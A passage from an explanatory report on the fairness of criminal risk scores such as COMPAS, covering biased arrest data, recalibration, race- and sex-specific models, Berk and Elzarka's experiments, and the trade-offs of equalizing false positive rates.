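When the researchers entered wrong values, accuracy fell, and a wrong β also brought back the systematic errors. They doubt that anyone knows these values well enough for crime. Their second example is diabetes, where blood tests can find undiagnosed cases, but no such test exists for undetected crime. The blood tests show that about 29 percent of Americans with diabetes but no health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16 percent of those with insurance.

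Mayson objects to corrections of this kind because the size of the distortion is almost never known. She argues that if past data do not reliably represent the events that matter, courts should stop using them to predict those events. Mikhaeil and colleagues offer a weaker defence, that every prediction of crime from arrests assumes something about detection. An ordinary model leaves that assumption implicit, while a measurement model lets the analyst vary it and see how far the scores move. If plausible detection rates reverse the order of two groups, as in the table, a court has good reason not to rely on the comparison.

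### Rescaling scores and changing cutoffs

Agencies often recalibrate a score, which means rescaling it so that its stated probabilities match past outcomes. Pollanen proves that this leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged if everyone stays in the same order. Let S be the score, t the cutoff and f any strictly increasing function. Then S ≥ t exactly when f(S) ≥ f(t), so the old score with cutoff t and the new score with cutoff f(t) flag the same people. Sensitivity and the false positive rate therefore stay the same, and so does the likelihood ratio, which is the first divided by the second. Recalibration can make the stated probabilities more accurate, but it cannot prevent any false positives unless the new cutoff differs from f(t).

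The proof covers only a single rescaling applied to everyone. If an agency rescales each group separately, the order of scores stays the same within each group but changes between groups. In the worked example, a shared cutoff of 80 percent risk then works like a cutoff of three arrests in group A and four in group B. Rescaling by group restores accuracy only if the extra arrests record real offences.

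Separate scales, separate cutoffs and discounts on one group's arrests all treat people with the same record differently because of their group. When the group is a race, this raises a constitutional problem in the United States. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that courts treat government decisions based explicitly on race as suspect, and allow them only in limited cases that serve a compelling interest. Mayson reports that scholars generally think using race in a risk score would be unconstitutional, although she argues that it could make scores fairer and more accurate.

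Courts have been more accepting of risk scores that account for sex than of those that account for race. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 were rearrested about as often as men with a score of 5. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women, and its supreme court approved this in 2016 because separate tools improved accuracy. That case concerned due process, and the court did not rule on equal protection.

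### Training on white defendants

Berk and Elzarka looked for a correction that critics of racial bias might accept, without deciding whether the critics were right. They had data on 300,000 people arraigned after an arrest, 67 percent Black and 32 percent white. Their models forecast one of three outcomes after release: no arrest, a non-violent arrest or a violent arrest.

The researchers first trained a model on everyone, then trained a second on white defendants only and applied it to both groups, so that it would treat everyone as if they were white. Next, to offset heavier policing, they replaced each Black defendant's number of past arrests with its square root. Finally, they dropped that discount and trained the model on white defendants again, giving less weight to violent rearrests. The table shows the results, with error rates calculated from the researchers' counts. A false positive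 here is a forecast of violent arrest for someone who had none.

| Model | Forecast violent, white / Black | False positive rate, white / Black | Sensitivity, white / Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone | 12% / 12% | 10.6% / 10.3% | 25% / 27% |
| Trained on white defendants | 9% / 16% | 8.4% / 14.1% | 23% / 28% |
| Same, with square root of Black defendants' arrests | 9% / 21% | 8.4% / 19.7% | 23% / 31% |
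| Trained on white defendants, violent rearrests weighted less | 3% / 5% | 2.1% / 4.6% | 9% / 9% |

The ordinary model had almost no racial gap, but training only on white defendants created one. This fits the mechanism described earlier, because the model then scores everyone's arrests by what arrests indicate about white defendants. Real differences between the groups could also produce this result.

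The square-root discount backfired. Berk and Elzarka suspect the model performed badly because it was trained on ordinary counts and then given transformed ones. Dividing the counts by two changed almost nothing, partly because the first few arrests matter most. The discount also did not change the item the model relied on most, the age at which a person was first charged as an adult.

Giving violent rearrests less weight narrowed the gap in false positive rates from 5.7 to 2.5 percentage points. But the ratio between the rates rose from 1.7 to 2.2, and the model now missed 91 percent of the people who were rearrested for violence. The change worked much like a stricter cutoff. Berk and Elzarka stress the harm to victims, noting that 92 percent of homicide victims in the city were Black.

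Berk and Elzarka report no model that kept petty and juvenile arrests, so it is unknown whether dropping those arrests explains the small gap in the ordinary model. They also found that retuning a model could move its percentages by several points, sometimes in favor of one race and sometimes the other.

### Forcing false positive rates to be equal

A court could skip these repairs and simply choose cutoffs that give both groups the same false positive rate. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this can harm both groups. In their example from Broward County, they take a 25 percent risk as the best cutoff. Equal false positive rates would require cutoffs of about 31 percent for Black defendants and 17 percent for white defendants. (Their text attaches the two figures to the opposite groups, but their explanation requires this order.)

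The court would then detain white defendants whose risk was too low to justify it. It would also release Black defendants with risks between 25 and 31 percent, and much of the resulting violence would be against Black victims. Mayson cites an earlier analysis of the same county, which estimated that equalizing false positive rates would increase violent crime by 7 percent if the number of people detained stayed the same. She adds that requiring equal false positive rates is incoherent as a rule for assessing risk, because it groups people by what they will do later, which nobody knows when the court decides.

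Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that such calculations measure accuracy against the wrong outcome. If rearrest is a biased measure of crime, predicting it less accurately need not reduce public safety. In the worked example, suppose a court moves 100 flags from people in group B with three past arrests to people in group A with three past arrests. The number of those flagged who are rearrested falls from 43 to 32, so an audit based on rearrest would show 11 fewer correct flags. But the number who reoffend rises from 61 to 81, so the flags correctly identify 20 more people who reoffend.

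Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, study a model in which some positive cases in one group are labeled negative, as happens when people reoffend without being caught. Training for accuracy on these labels can produce the wrong rule. They prove that, under certain conditions, requiring equal sensitivity in both groups recovers the rule that is most accurate for the true outcome. Random mislabeling does not change measured sensitivity, so that rule still meets the requirement. Mislabeling does change measured false positive rates, so requiring those to be equal as well can exclude the best rule.

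The conditions are demanding. The groups must have equal true base rates, the best rule must flag the same share of each group and make errors equally often in both, and the labels must not be too noisy. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) identifies further cases in which the method works. Users can apply the constraint without estimating the bias, but they need to know something about the bias to tell whether the constraint will work.

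The worked example does not meet these conditions because group B's records are more informative than group A's. Equal sensitivity would require a cutoff of about five arrests in group B, which would lower that group's false positive rate to 0.4 percent, compared with 1.4 percent in group A. Equalising the measured false positive rates would work better here, leaving true rates of about 1.6 and 1.4 percent. The result could differ with other detection rates or less informative records.

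Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are right that measuring accuracy against arrests cannot settle how large the drawbacks of equal error rates are. But the same lack of data prevents them from showing that equal error rates would make COMPAS more accurate at predicting crime. Their reply is strongest for scores that predict any arrest, because detection is most unequal there. The Broward County example used violent arrests, for which national data show much smaller differences in detection, so the drawbacks that Corbett-Davies and Goel describe are harder to dismiss in that case.
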